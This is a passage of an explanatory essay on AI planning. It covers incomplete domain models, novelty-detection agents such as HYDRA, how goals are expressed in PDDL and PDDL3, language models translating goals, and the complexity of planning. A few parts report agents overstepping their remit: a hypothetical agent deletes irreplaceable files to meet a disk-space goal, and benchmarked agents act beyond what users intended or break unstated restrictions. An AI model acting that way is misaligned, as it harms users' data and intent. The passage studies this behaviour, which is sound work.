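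If the robot diagnosed a trolley blocking an archway as it would a shut door, it would record the archway as closed and find no plan, although it might have been able to push the trolley aside. The archway would also stay closed in the model after someone took the trolley away.

This failure is at least detectable. Suppose instead that someone has just painted the floor of room 3. The robot rolls across it, leaves tracks, and puts box 1 down in the wet paint. Every sensor reading matches the model's predictions, and the goal is met. As with the tetracycline, the vocabulary can't express what went wrong.

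Modellers sometimes leave real possibilities out of a domain on purpose. *Risk-Aware HTN Planning Domain Models for Autonomous Vehicles and Satellites* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello) describes a model from a 2020 planning competition in which a satellite can power only one instrument at a time. Real missions often need several at once, at the risk of a power failure. Leaving this out makes the problem easier for planners, but such a model does not distinguish between actions left out for simplicity and actions that are really impossible.

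### General knowledge, or no central model

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987, expanded 1991), Lenat and Feigenbaum compare an expert system to someone on a high plateau. The system performs well up to the edge of its knowledge, where its performance drops sharply. People are competent over a broader range, and their performance declines more gradually, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then a comparison with water pipes, which suggests looking for leaks, and finally switching the device off and on or hitting it.

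Their remedy, the Breadth Hypothesis, is to give programs the same layers and the ability to draw analogies from distant subjects. One of their examples is a factory scheduling system. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people realise that the machine can still take large parts but not small ones that might fall through. The typical expert system describes the machine at a single level of detail, with no base plate, so it can't work this out.

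Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply the general layers of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that they had less hard evidence for the value of breadth than for that of specialised knowledge. A system with general knowledge also needs something to trigger its use. MYCIN's rules matched the cholera case, so even with general medical knowledge to fall back on, MYCIN would not have used it without also checking the answers its rules produced.

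In reply to the 1991 version, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from sweeping hypotheses to a building programme without working out what it takes for a symbol to mean something. In his view, meaning depends on how and where an agent uses a representation, so a store of facts detached from any use leaves out much of what makes them knowledge. The robot's archway illustrates the point, since whether it is "open" with a trolley in it depends on whether one wants to drive through it, squeeze past or see into the next room. Lenat and Feigenbaum preferred to settle such questions by building the knowledge base and seeing where it failed. That would be a sensible reply if the failures showed which facts were missing, but it is weaker if the problem is treating knowledge as a stock of facts.

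Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to do without the central model. He argued that researchers had defined formal descriptions of the world and assumed that the senses could supply them. His own robots had layers of simple controllers that linked sensors fairly directly to motors. One layer might avoid collisions while another made the robot wander or explore. Such a robot can steer away from a trolley without classifying it, because it only needs a sensor reading that something is close.

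In *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, Müller (2007) argues that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional ones but lack central control. Critics often took Brooks to be rejecting representation altogether. A robot without central control deals well with unfamiliar obstacles, but it would still drive over the wet paint, because a sensor that detects nearby objects doesn't detect paint. Its purpose is also spread across its controllers, so nobody can change its goal by replacing a single line, as they could with a planner's "box 1 in room 3".

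### Tests with hidden changes

From 2019 to 2023 DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded a programme called SAIL-ON to build agents that could cope with unannounced changes in their world. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that in earlier research the same people had often designed both the agent and the surprises, so the surprises were not really unexpected. DARPA therefore put a firewall between the ten teams that built agents and the six that evaluated them.

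In each trial, an agent first played normal rounds of a game such as Monopoly, Angry Birds or a version of Minecraft. The evaluators then changed the game at a point unknown to the agent. They sorted the changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess examples, such as adding columns to the board, swapping the starting positions of rooks and bishops, or returning captured pieces after a delay. A baseline agent that could not adapt went through the same trial.

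Two of the programme's scores measure recovery. Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The adaptive agent's "reaction performance" is 60/80, or 0.75, because it wins three quarters as often as the baseline originally did. Its "task improvement" is 60/(60 + 30), or about 0.67, where 0.5 would mean no improvement over the baseline. Other scores measure how many rounds an agent took to notice the change and how often it raised a false alarm.

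One of these agents, HYDRA, shows how detection works. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built it around PDDL+, an extension of PDDL that can also describe things that happen without the agent acting, such as the flight of a bird after it leaves the slingshot. One monitor raises an alarm if an object's type is missing from the planning model, or if the image classifier has too little confidence in its label. Another simulates the plan in the model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones:

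```
C = (1/|τ|) · Σᵢ γⁱ · ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖
```

Here |τ| is the length of the observed run, and the double bars stand for the distance between two states. The discount γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later mismatches less weight, because small sensor errors build up over time. If γ is 0.9, a mismatch at step 1 counts at 90% of its size and one at step 10 at about 35%. HYDRA treats the model as inconsistent with the world only if the score exceeds a threshold, which the model's designer sets by hand:

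| Domain | What the score measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ (balancing a pole on a cart) | Distance between predicted and observed states | 0.009 |
| Science Birds (an Angry Birds simulator) | 50 for each pig whose survival the model got wrong, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 |
| PogoStick (crafting in Minecraft) | Difference in the number of objects, plus weighted differences in other properties | 2 |

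The thresholds vary because the models differ in accuracy. The pole model is accurate enough for a tiny discrepancy to be suspicious, while the model of colliding birds and blocks is so rough that a similar threshold would constantly produce false alarms. When HYDRA infers that its world has changed, it searches for modifications to the PDDL+ model that would make its predictions match its observations. Mohan and colleagues found that this let HYDRA adapt to certain types of change after few interactions.

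Holder and colleagues report that agents' recovery from a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, partly because some agents were using methods that the change did not affect. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly player that avoids complete plans and adjusts its policy as the game develops. An agent that commits to less in advance makes fewer assumptions that a change can break. The player came first on most measures in one of the programme's independent evaluations.

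The programme also found that describing a change did not significantly help an agent adapt to it, but descriptions did help language-model agents in a newer experiment. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) broke one unstated assumption in each computer task, for instance by making a folder read-only. Average success on three collections of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. They kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so typical changes would do less damage. The agents often saw evidence of the change without working out its cause, and telling them what had changed recovered a substantial part of the lost success. The SAIL-ON descriptions may have been too general to help, since knowing that a change concerns "relations" is much less useful than knowing which folder is read-only.

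### What a repair can change

An agent can learn to detect that its model has failed if the failure affects something it measures. HYDRA's score would register the trolley even though HYDRA has no concept of trolleys, because the model predicts that the robot will be in room 1, but the robot is still in room 2. The wet paint would score zero because no variable in the model describes the state of the floor, so the prediction would match the observation.

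Repair is harder, because it depends on whether the model can represent what changed. HYDRA's Science Birds model includes gravity as a number, 9.8. If someone altered the simulator's gravity, a repair program could try other values, simulate the same shot with each, and keep the one that best matched the observed flight. In the archway example, the same kind of search might mark the arch as closed. That change would perfectly predict the robot's failure to get through, and the score would return to zero, but the repaired model still wouldn't lead the robot to push the trolley aside.

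Mohan and colleagues advise designers to model as many relevant aspects of the environment as feasible, so that a repair has something to adjust. But they observe that the possible changes are infinite, and a richer model slows planning. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) defines its agent as starting with a finite set of known predicates. The preconditions and effects of every known action come from that set, so rearranging them can't produce a concept that none of the predicates expresses.

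Recent systems address this problem by obtaining new predicates from a language model. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025) describes agents that can request a missing fluent or a change to an action. If a user asks for the blue block on top of the red one and the model has no colours, the agents add colours. In *SCOPE* (2026), an agent can explore and handle objects to extend its symbolic description before it plans. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) describes an agent that sets itself planning problems partly to discover new symbolic structure, although it must still state each goal in predicates it already has.

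A language model has far more concepts than any project team could write down, including "trolley", so lacking a concept that people already have is much less of an obstacle than it was in 1984. The agent still needs true statements about what follows from the new predicate, such as that one can push a trolley, and something has to prompt it to query the model. A goal that mentions colour would do so, but wet paint in a room that the robot has crossed a thousand times may not.

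No fixed vocabulary can cover everything that might happen, whether people wrote it or a program learned it. Some events are new to everyone, as Legionnaires' disease was when doctors first saw it. An agent may be able to investigate such an event. HYDRA's Minecraft player, for example, tries mining unfamiliar objects when its usual methods fail. Where experiments are dangerous, the safest response is still roughly what MYCIN did with the new bacterium, which was to report that it didn't recognise the case and leave the decision to a person.

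## Goals that the vocabulary cannot express

The delivery robot that left tracks in the wet paint had achieved its goal, and nobody could have given it a better one. A planner's goal is a statement built from the predicates and quantities in its domain model, which together make up its goal vocabulary. The robot's author can specify that any box should end up in any room, or that the robot should finish with an empty hand, but the vocabulary has no terms for specifying a floor without tracks.

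A request can fail to fit the vocabulary for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected requests from colleagues at Filuta AI, a company that uses planners to test video games. Some of them appear here beside requests for the delivery robot:

| Why the request does not fit | Delivery robot | Game test | What is missing |
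|---|---|---|---|
| No predicate for the thing wanted | Leave no tracks | "hide under a staircase" | A predicate, and its place in every action that affects it |
| A matter of degree | Deliver box 1 as quickly as you can | "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" | A quantity to minimise or maximise |
| About the way to the goal | Don't let the battery run low on the way | Eliminate two opponents within ten seconds | A condition on the course of the plan |
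| Ambiguous | Fetch the box (there are two) | "build an army of 5 tanks" (there are several types) | An answer from the person asking |

A planner's goal is true or false of a single plan, and a few of the testers' requests could not be put in that form. One was to verify that a player can't put two buildings in the same place, which means showing that no plan leads to that state. Another was to check that a rifleman takes longer than a rocket launcher to destroy a tank, which means comparing two plans. Adding predicates would not turn either request into a goal.

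### One aim in three notations

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants box 1 in room 3 "without running the battery down". PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, lets an author declare numeric quantities, so the model can include the robot's charge. Say it starts at 50 out of 100. A move uses 10, picking up or putting down a box uses 5, and a new action in room 3 recharges the battery fully. The author could then state the aim in any of these ways:

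```
1.  (:goal (and (in box1 room3) (>= (charge) 20)))

2.  (:constraints (always (>= (charge) 20)))

3.  (:constraints (preference reserve (always (>= (charge) 20))))
    (:metric minimize (+ (total-time) (* 4 (is-violated reserve))))
```

Version 1 is a numeric goal and applies only to the final state. The other two, which keep the original goal line, use PDDL3, the extension that Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe. In version 2 the charge must stay at 20 or more throughout the plan. Version 3 turns this into a preference, which a plan may violate at a penalty of 4. If every action takes one unit of time, the best plans are:

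| Statement | Best plan | Steps | Lowest charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery not mentioned | The usual delivery | 5 | 10 |
| Numeric goal | The usual delivery, then recharge | 6 | 10 |
| Condition on the whole plan | Recharge first, then deliver | 8 | 40 |
| Preference, penalty 4 | Recharge first, then deliver | 8 | 40 |
| Preference, penalty 2 | The usual delivery | 5 | 10 |

The numeric goal lets the robot run the battery down as long as it recharges by the end. To use any of the three, the author also has to find out how much charge each action uses and write it into the domain model. Somebody also had to choose the number 20, which the owner never mentioned.

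Conditions on the whole plan give the planner more work. The 2006 planning competition introduced PDDL3, and *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini and Saetti, 2009) later listed strict constraints among the problems that still needed research. One common approach is to translate the constraints into an ordinary planning problem. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for conditions without numbers. For an `always` condition, the translation adds a precondition to each action, requiring that the condition still hold afterwards. For a `sometime` condition, it adds a bookkeeping fact that becomes true once the condition has held, and requires that fact to be true at the end of the plan.

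The modellers of the dungeon game did the first of these by hand when they wrote "stay alive" into the `move` action. With a translator, the constraint stays on its own line, and the program rewrites the preconditions whenever the constraint changes. The older translators first generate a separate version of each action for every combination of objects, so an action that lifts a tower of two blocks becomes 9,900 actions in a world of 100 blocks. Mantenoglou and colleagues' methods avoid this step.

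PDDL3 still can't express some goals. Its constraints describe states rather than actions, and one constraint can't contain another, so Gerevini and Long had to leave "whenever the rover is low on energy, go to the charger and stay until full" for a future version.

### Putting numbers on preferences

Preferences look like a large addition to what a planner can pursue, but Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that they add nothing to a language that already has action costs. Their translation works as follows:

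1. Add an `end` action, after which none of the ordinary actions is available.
2. For each preference p, add a new compulsory goal p′.
3. Add an action `collect(p)`, which achieves p′ at no cost but requires p to be true.
4. Add an action `forgo(p)`, which achieves p′ when p is false, at a cost equal to the value of p.

The optimal plan for the translated problem corresponds to the best plan for the original. On 110 test problems, an ordinary planner given the translated versions found the best plan 97 times, while the best of three planners built for preferences found it 34 times.

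The machine's part is therefore fairly easy, but the author still has to supply the values, which is harder than it looks. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) gives the example of someone with three jobs to finish who would like a coffee break, preferably a sociable one, would like to review a paper, and wants to get home at a reasonable time. The metric, where lower is better, adds 5 points per hour, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 for having no break at all and 1 for not reviewing the paper. A four-hour plan with none of the extras scores 20 + 7 = 27, while an eight-hour plan with all of them scores 40. The plan that satisfies every preference comes out worse because the extras together are worth only 7 points, or 1.4 hours. Someone who wants to be home at a reasonable time probably minds the eighth hour more than the fifth, but this metric adds the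 same 5 points for each.

PDDL3 also counts a preference as either satisfied or violated. Under version 3 above, letting the charge dip to 19 once incurs the same penalty as draining the battery. An author can work around this by writing several preferences at different levels. One competition problem about buying goods expressed "store as much as possible" as three preferences for each type of goods, with penalties of 12, 10 and 8.

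NASA ran into this problem with MAPGEN, the system its staff used to plan each day's activities for the two Mars rovers that landed in 2004. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that it was not feasible to encode everything that made a plan good, such as which combination of cancelled observations would hurt the scientists least. MAPGEN had a "plan all" command that fitted in a near-optimal number of observations, but staff rarely used it because the plans were hard to explain at the daily approval meeting and often fell short on preferences that nobody had encoded. Instead, the planners added a few observations at a time and judged the result themselves.

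### Ninety requests from game testers

Writing a formal goal also takes someone who knows the notation. At Filuta, one domain model can serve hundreds of tests and the game supplies the initial state, but people still have to write the goals for each test. Balyo and colleagues tested whether language models could write these goals. They used 90 requests across eight domains, four from planning competitions and four based on video games (two strategy games, a shooter and a city-building adventure). Half of the requests could not be stated as PDDL goals in their domains. More than half of the requests came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL and had not seen the domain models.

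Each of six language models from 2025 received the domain model, a list of objects and the request, with instructions to return either a goal clause or a short explanation beginning "Goal cannot be expressed". A PDDL expert checked any formal goal that differed from the reference answers. For the inexpressible requests, a refusal counted as correct regardless of the explanation.

| Model | Correct | Formal goal for an inexpressible request | Refusal of an expressible request | Average response time |
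|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 | 5.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 | 15.8 s |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 | 8.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 | 4.1 s |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 | 11.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 | 1.6 s |

Only one response, from Claude Opus 4, had invalid syntax. Judging by the percentages, four of the models each made one or two further errors, presumably by mistranslating requests that the vocabulary could express. The best and worst models differ by only three or four requests out of 90, which is too few to rank them. Newer models would probably do better.

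The inexpressible requests all came from the shooter and strategy domains. The requests for the competition domains were all expressible and often close to PDDL already ("Shot 1 must contain cocktail 4"), so part of the test was easy. One request classed as expressible, for 40,000 resources "as fast as possible", can only be partly expressed, because the models had to return only a goal clause, which can include the amount but not the demand for speed.

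Together, the six models produced 18 formal goals for inexpressible requests and refused unnecessarily nine times. The first kind of error is worse. A tester who gets a refusal can reword the request or ask for a new predicate. But if a model turns "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun" into the goal that the bot is dead, the planner may have the player shoot it with a pistol. The plan reaches the goal, and the tester records that the shotgun works. No later step compares the plan with the original request. At the observed rate of one in 15 inexpressible requests, a batch of 300 requests, half of them inexpressible, would produce about ten such tests.

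That rate also depended on the prompt. An earlier prompt produced many more of these errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. A prompt that simply asks for a translation will probably produce more of them.

Automatic checks don't catch the problem reliably. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues had a language model write whole problem files, including the initial facts and the goal. They accepted a file if it fitted the domain, led to a valid plan and passed a review by the same language model. On problems involving time or numbers, 73% of files passed in the better of two set-ups, but only 7% matched the reference version. The comparison was strict, so a correct file could fail to match. But when people checked 24 files by hand, they found that three of the 12 the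 reviewing model had accepted misrepresented the task.

### What the author wanted but did not state

Even when the vocabulary can express a goal, the goal can leave out most of what its author cares about. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy road. They also describe a software agent that gets disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable files.

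They propose standing instructions that apply whatever the goal is. `dont-disturb(C)` means that no action may make C false where it was true at the start:

```
if W₀ ⊨ Cθ  then  Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ     for every step j
```

W₀ is the description of the world at the start, Wⱼ is the description after step j, ⊨ means "implies", and θ fills in particular objects. `restore(C)` is weaker than `dont-disturb` because the agent may make C false along the way, but it must make C true again by the end unless the goal itself requires C to be false. A user's order overrides `restore` but not `dont-disturb`.

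For the disk, the instruction would be not to disturb the condition "this file is on tape or still exists" for any file. Before adding a deletion to its plan, the planner checks whether the file is on tape. If it isn't, the planner can add a step that copies it there, or look for another way to free space. If there is no safe way, the agent refuses the request.

Someone still has to think of each thing worth protecting. An instruction to restore everything would cover forgotten cases, but only for facts the model has predicates for. The delivery robot would return to room 2 but leave its tracks in the paint, because the model has no predicate for them.

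An author may also omit something from a goal because of a mistaken belief about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (2023) formalises this case for planning. For example, an owner who wrongly thinks the robot recharges whenever it passes the charger has no reason to mention the battery, so the goal they write is incomplete for the real robot.

### Goals in ordinary language

An agent built on a language model can take its goal as a sentence, so its owner can ask it to leave no tracks in the paint even if nobody has written a predicate for paint. The owner can also ask it to be quick, or to avoid running the battery down, without choosing any numbers. The narrow range of goals available in 1971 was therefore a limitation of the notation used at the time, and PDDL had already removed part of that limitation by 2006.

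But the agent now has to interpret the sentence. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if its wording and context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. For example, "Fetch the box" is underspecified in a room with two boxes. A PDDL goal, by contrast, has the same meaning every time a planner reads it, though it may be a poor statement of what its author wants.

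*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when parts of a request are vague or missing. It tested five language models in each of four agent programs on 48 computer tasks, in 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57 percentage points. When the restrictions were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions fell by 73 points.

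Both large drops partly reflect how the test was run. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about the goal counted as not finishing. In half of the runs with unclear restrictions, the request left the restrictions out, so the agents, like the robot with the pothole, were breaking rules nobody had told them. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would rescue much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the violations. An agent tends to stop when its goal is missing, but it can carry on when a restriction is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly found that coding agents given harmless but incomplete instructions acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended.

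An agent that accepts ordinary language can thus be given any goal a person can put into words, but it has to work out what the words mean. Skipping the translation into a formal language also removes a chance to catch ambiguity. Someone translating "build an army of 5 tanks" into PDDL has to pick a type of tank from the model's list, and may notice then that the request doesn't specify one. An agent that works directly from the sentence can start building before anyone notices.

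## How planning and inference slow down as models grow

Every object or predicate that an author adds to a model, to state a new goal or cover a new kind of failure, gives the planner more to search. The delivery model, with two boxes and three rooms, has only 45 possible states. With 30 boxes and 20 rooms, there are 20³⁰ arrangements of the boxes alone, or about 10³⁹. A computer checking a billion arrangements per second would take more than 10²² years to check them all, and each extra box multiplies the number of arrangements by 20.

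The number of actions grows too. Most planners start by grounding the model, which means filling the blanks in each action with every possible combination of objects. An action with five blanks and 100 objects has 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, ground versions. At 100 bytes each, they would fill a terabyte. Object types reduce the number. If a driver takes a package by truck from one place to another, and the 100 objects are drivers, packages, trucks and places, with 25 of each, the action has about 9.8 million versions. Planners also discard versions that can never apply. The delivery robot's `move` has 18 ground versions, but only four of them go through a passage that joins the two rooms.

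### What the complexity results establish

A planner can treat the states as places on a map and look for a route. Helmert (2009) notes in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that this takes time polynomial in the size of the map, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. But each fact added to the model can double the size of the map.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, instead measured the difficulty against the length of the model. He studied a very simple kind of planning, in which actions contain no variables and each precondition or effect is a single fact being true or false. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This holds even if no action has more than two preconditions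 and two effects.

Planning needs only modest memory because a program can reuse it. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so with n facts it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To test whether a plan of a given maximum length connects two states, the program tries every state as a halfway point and tests the two halves in the same way, one after the other. This needs only about n levels of halving, but trying every state at every level takes an enormous amount of time.

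Bylander showed that planning is hard by turning computations into planning problems. Facts describe the contents of a computer's memory, actions describe its steps, and a plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every problem would therefore give a fast way to find the result of any computation with limited memory, and few researchers expect one to exist. Planning remains NP-hard even when each action has one precondition and one effect, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues were still investigating whether it is any harder than that in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026).

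Richer languages can make planning undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. David Chapman proved this for a language in which actions could introduce new objects, and later work traced the undecidability to the unlimited supply of objects. Numbers can have the same effect because they allow infinitely many states. Suitable bounds on the numbers make the problem decidable again, according to *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024). The delivery robot's battery doesn't cause this problem, since its charge changes in steps of 5 between 0 and 100.

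Bylander points out that his results do not depend on the planning method, or on whether the actions are written out or available only through a function that returns their effects. A learned world model is such a function, so replacing a hand-written model with a learned one, or asking a language model to write the plan directly, doesn't remove the worst case.

### Easy problems in a hard class

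Even when a worst-case result shows that some problems are hard, all the problems in a given domain may be easy. To deliver 30 boxes among 20 rooms in a row, with every door open, the robot can take one box at a time. It needs at most 19 moves to reach each box and 19 to carry it, plus a pick-up and a put-down, so the whole plan has at most 1,200 steps. A short program can write out this plan without searching through the 10³⁹ arrangements.

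In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) found that in almost all of the standard test domains, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. Finding the shortest plan is often much harder. In block stacking, for example, a robot can easily reach the goal by unstacking everything first, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. In some domains, finding any plan at all is hard. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete.

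Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". They rule out a planner that is guaranteed to be fast on every problem, but someone choosing a planner for a warehouse needs to know how it performs on warehouse problems. Bylander himself suggested studying average running times and the structure of particular domains.

### How extra knowledge can slow a system down

Rules about where to look can shorten a program's search, but checking them takes time. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, measured this trade-off in PRODIGY, a planner that used its own successes and failures to learn rules for preferring or rejecting actions. A rule is useful only if it saves more search time than the program spends testing whether it applies, so learning can make a system slower. Researchers call this the utility problem.

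Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps of one millisecond each, or one second. The program then learns 1,000 rules that cut the search to 200 steps, but it has to test every rule at each step, and each test takes 0.01 milliseconds. Each step now takes 11 milliseconds, so the whole search takes 2.2 seconds.

PRODIGY estimated how much time each rule took and saved as it worked, and discarded those that didn't save time overall. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, it typically kept only about 20% of its rules and became two to three times faster, close to the speedup from hand-written rules.

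Discarding rules also limits how much knowledge a system can hold. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, tried to make matching faster instead. He tested a varied group of systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules, about 16 times as many as XCON had in 1987. They used Rete, a matching method that stores partial matches between steps so that the program doesn't have to start again each time. Matching time still grew in proportion to the number of rules. Much of that time went to rules that could not apply because nothing matched one of their conditions. Doorenbos changed Rete to skip this work, which greatly reduced or eliminated the slowdown in every system he tested.

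A single badly constrained rule can still produce too many matches to store practically. *CORGI* (Weitekamp, 2025) gives the example of a rule that picks any five of 100 objects, which has 10¹⁰ matches and would require Rete to use 400 gigabytes to store them. An experienced rule author would split it into five rules that each pick one object. Programs that learn rules don't use such tricks, and Weitekamp's own learning agents regularly produced rules of this kind. His matcher finds matches one at a time, and the work of finding one grows only with the square of the number of objects. Any matcher would still have to generate all 10¹⁰ matches if a program needed them.

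### Estimating distance by ignoring what actions undo

Between 1998 and 2004, planners became able to solve far larger problems, mainly because of better heuristics, which are estimates of how far a state is from the goal. These heuristics came from a simplified version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. Planning researchers call this simplification "ignoring delete lists", after the lists STRIPS used to remove facts.

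In the simplified delivery problem, the robot stays in room 2 even after it moves to room 1. A planner can find a relaxed plan, which solves the simplified problem, like this:

1. Move from room 2 to room 1, and also from room 2 to room 3. The robot now counts as being in all three rooms.
2. Pick up box 1 in room 1.
3. Put box 1 down in room 3, where the robot already is.

This takes four actions, so the estimate is 4. The real plan takes five because the robot has to carry the box back through room 2.

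The planner FF, which did best among the fully automatic systems at the 2000 planning competition, makes a relaxed plan for each state it considers:

| State | Estimated steps left | Actual steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 |
| After moving to room 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After moving to room 3 | 4 | 6 |
| After picking up box 2 | 5 | 6 |
| After moving to room 1 and picking up box 1 | 3 | 3 |

None of the three possible first actions lowers the estimate, so FF searches outwards until it finds a state with a lower estimate, which here takes two steps. It commits to that state and continues from there, and the estimate then falls by one at each step. FF also gives priority to actions in the relaxed plan, so it would not try picking up box 2 at the start. If this quick search fails, FF starts again with a slower, more thorough one.

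An earlier planner, HSP, used a cruder estimate. It gave each fact f a cost:

```
cost(f) = 0                          if f is already true
cost(f) = 1 + the smallest total precondition cost
              of any action that makes f true
```

HSP then added up the estimated steps for all the goals. Suppose the robot has to take both boxes to room 3. HSP estimates 4 steps for box 1 and 3 for box 2, which makes 7, but this counts the move to room 3 twice. FF's relaxed plan uses that move once, so its estimate is 6. The real plan takes 9 steps, so FF's estimate is less accurate here, but Hoffmann and Nebel preferred lower estimates because their search worked best with them.

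Relaxed plans are easy to find because no action can undo another, so the planner never has to backtrack. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so FF uses a reasonably short one. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that if there is no relaxed plan, there is no real plan either. So if the problem description mistakenly omits that the door is open, the planner can report failure without searching all the states.

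The method works badly when a plan can run out of something it needs. In the simplified problem, a robot keeps the charge it spends, so the estimate doesn't show that the battery will run out halfway. Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined 30 test domains to see how common such failures were. In 24 of them, the estimate identified every state from which the goal was unreachable. In 12 of those 24, FF's search would take only polynomial time if it had the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan. These results explain much of FF's success, but they also show that the tests of the time suited it. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged that they had developed FF on many of the same domains.

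### What planners could solve in 2023

By 2004, 12 of the 13 competition planners that did not guarantee the best plan used estimates based on relaxed plans. The 2023 competition had seven new domains, including Rubik's Cube, a board game with sliding robots and the practical problem of mapping quantum circuits onto hardware. For comparison, its organisers also ran LAMA, a planner that won in 2011. The scores in this table come from Fišer and Pommerening (2023), *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*. Each solved problem earned up to one point, so the scores in the first two rows are roughly comparable to the number of problems solved. In the third row, slower solutions earned fewer points.

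| Task | Time limit | Best entrant | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a provably cheapest plan | 30 minutes | Ragnarok, 77 | Blind search, 50 |
| Find a good plan | 30 minutes | Scorpion Maidu, 71.9 | LAMA, 68.8 |
| Find any plan quickly | 5 minutes | DecStar, 40.25 | LAMA, 40.28 |

After 12 years, only three entrants beat LAMA at finding good plans, and none beat it at finding plans quickly. Progress on those tasks had evidently slowed. However, Fišer and Pommerening warn against treating the winners as the state of the art, because different domains favor different methods.

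LAMA scored 17.9 on the quantum circuits but only 1.0 on Labyrinth, which had the same number of problems. In this game, the maze changes as the robot moves through it, so the robot may eventually be able to step between almost any two places, which makes grounding difficult.

Finding provably optimal plans remained hard. Blind search, which uses no distance estimate, outscored 11 of the 22 entrants. About half of the entrants could not properly handle the Rubik's Cube domain, but the same 11 would still have scored below blind search if that domain had been excluded. A good estimate takes time to compute, and even with one, proving that no better plan exists may require checking a vast number of states.

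A separate part of the competition tested planners that first learned about a domain from roughly 100 easy problems. The winner scored 508.5 out of 900, slightly less than the 517.6 scored by LAMA, which did no such learning.

### Expressiveness, speed and advice

PDDL can express numbers, conditional effects and constraints, but few planners may support a model that uses them. Chrpa and Vallati quote an anonymous reviewer who called it "almost a law" that each added language feature exponentially reduces both the number of planners that can handle a domain and their efficiency. In 2017 they advised modelers to use as few features as possible.

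The 2023 organisers used several of these features to make models easier to write, and provided a tool that translated most of the features away. According to Taitler and colleagues, planners often did better on the translated versions. In one puzzle domain, few planners solved anything until the tool had removed goals requiring certain facts to be false. Such translations let modellers keep the convenient notation, but they can make a model far larger, as translating away the conditional effects in the Rubik's Cube model would have done.

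Bylander found that guaranteeing fast planning required extreme restrictions on the planning language, such as allowing no preconditions at all, and thought these would exclude crucial knowledge about most domains.

Authors can also keep an expressive language and write advice for the planner. In Chrpa and Vallati's example, an empty truck that can carry one package should go only to places where a package is waiting, and a loaded truck should go straight to the package's destination. With such hand-written advice, the planner LAMA solved 19 problems in one domain instead of none, and 20 in another instead of 5. The benefit depended on the planner and the domain. In a third domain, LAMA solved 14 problems with or without the advice, and in a fourth, advice reduced another planner's total from 7 to 3.

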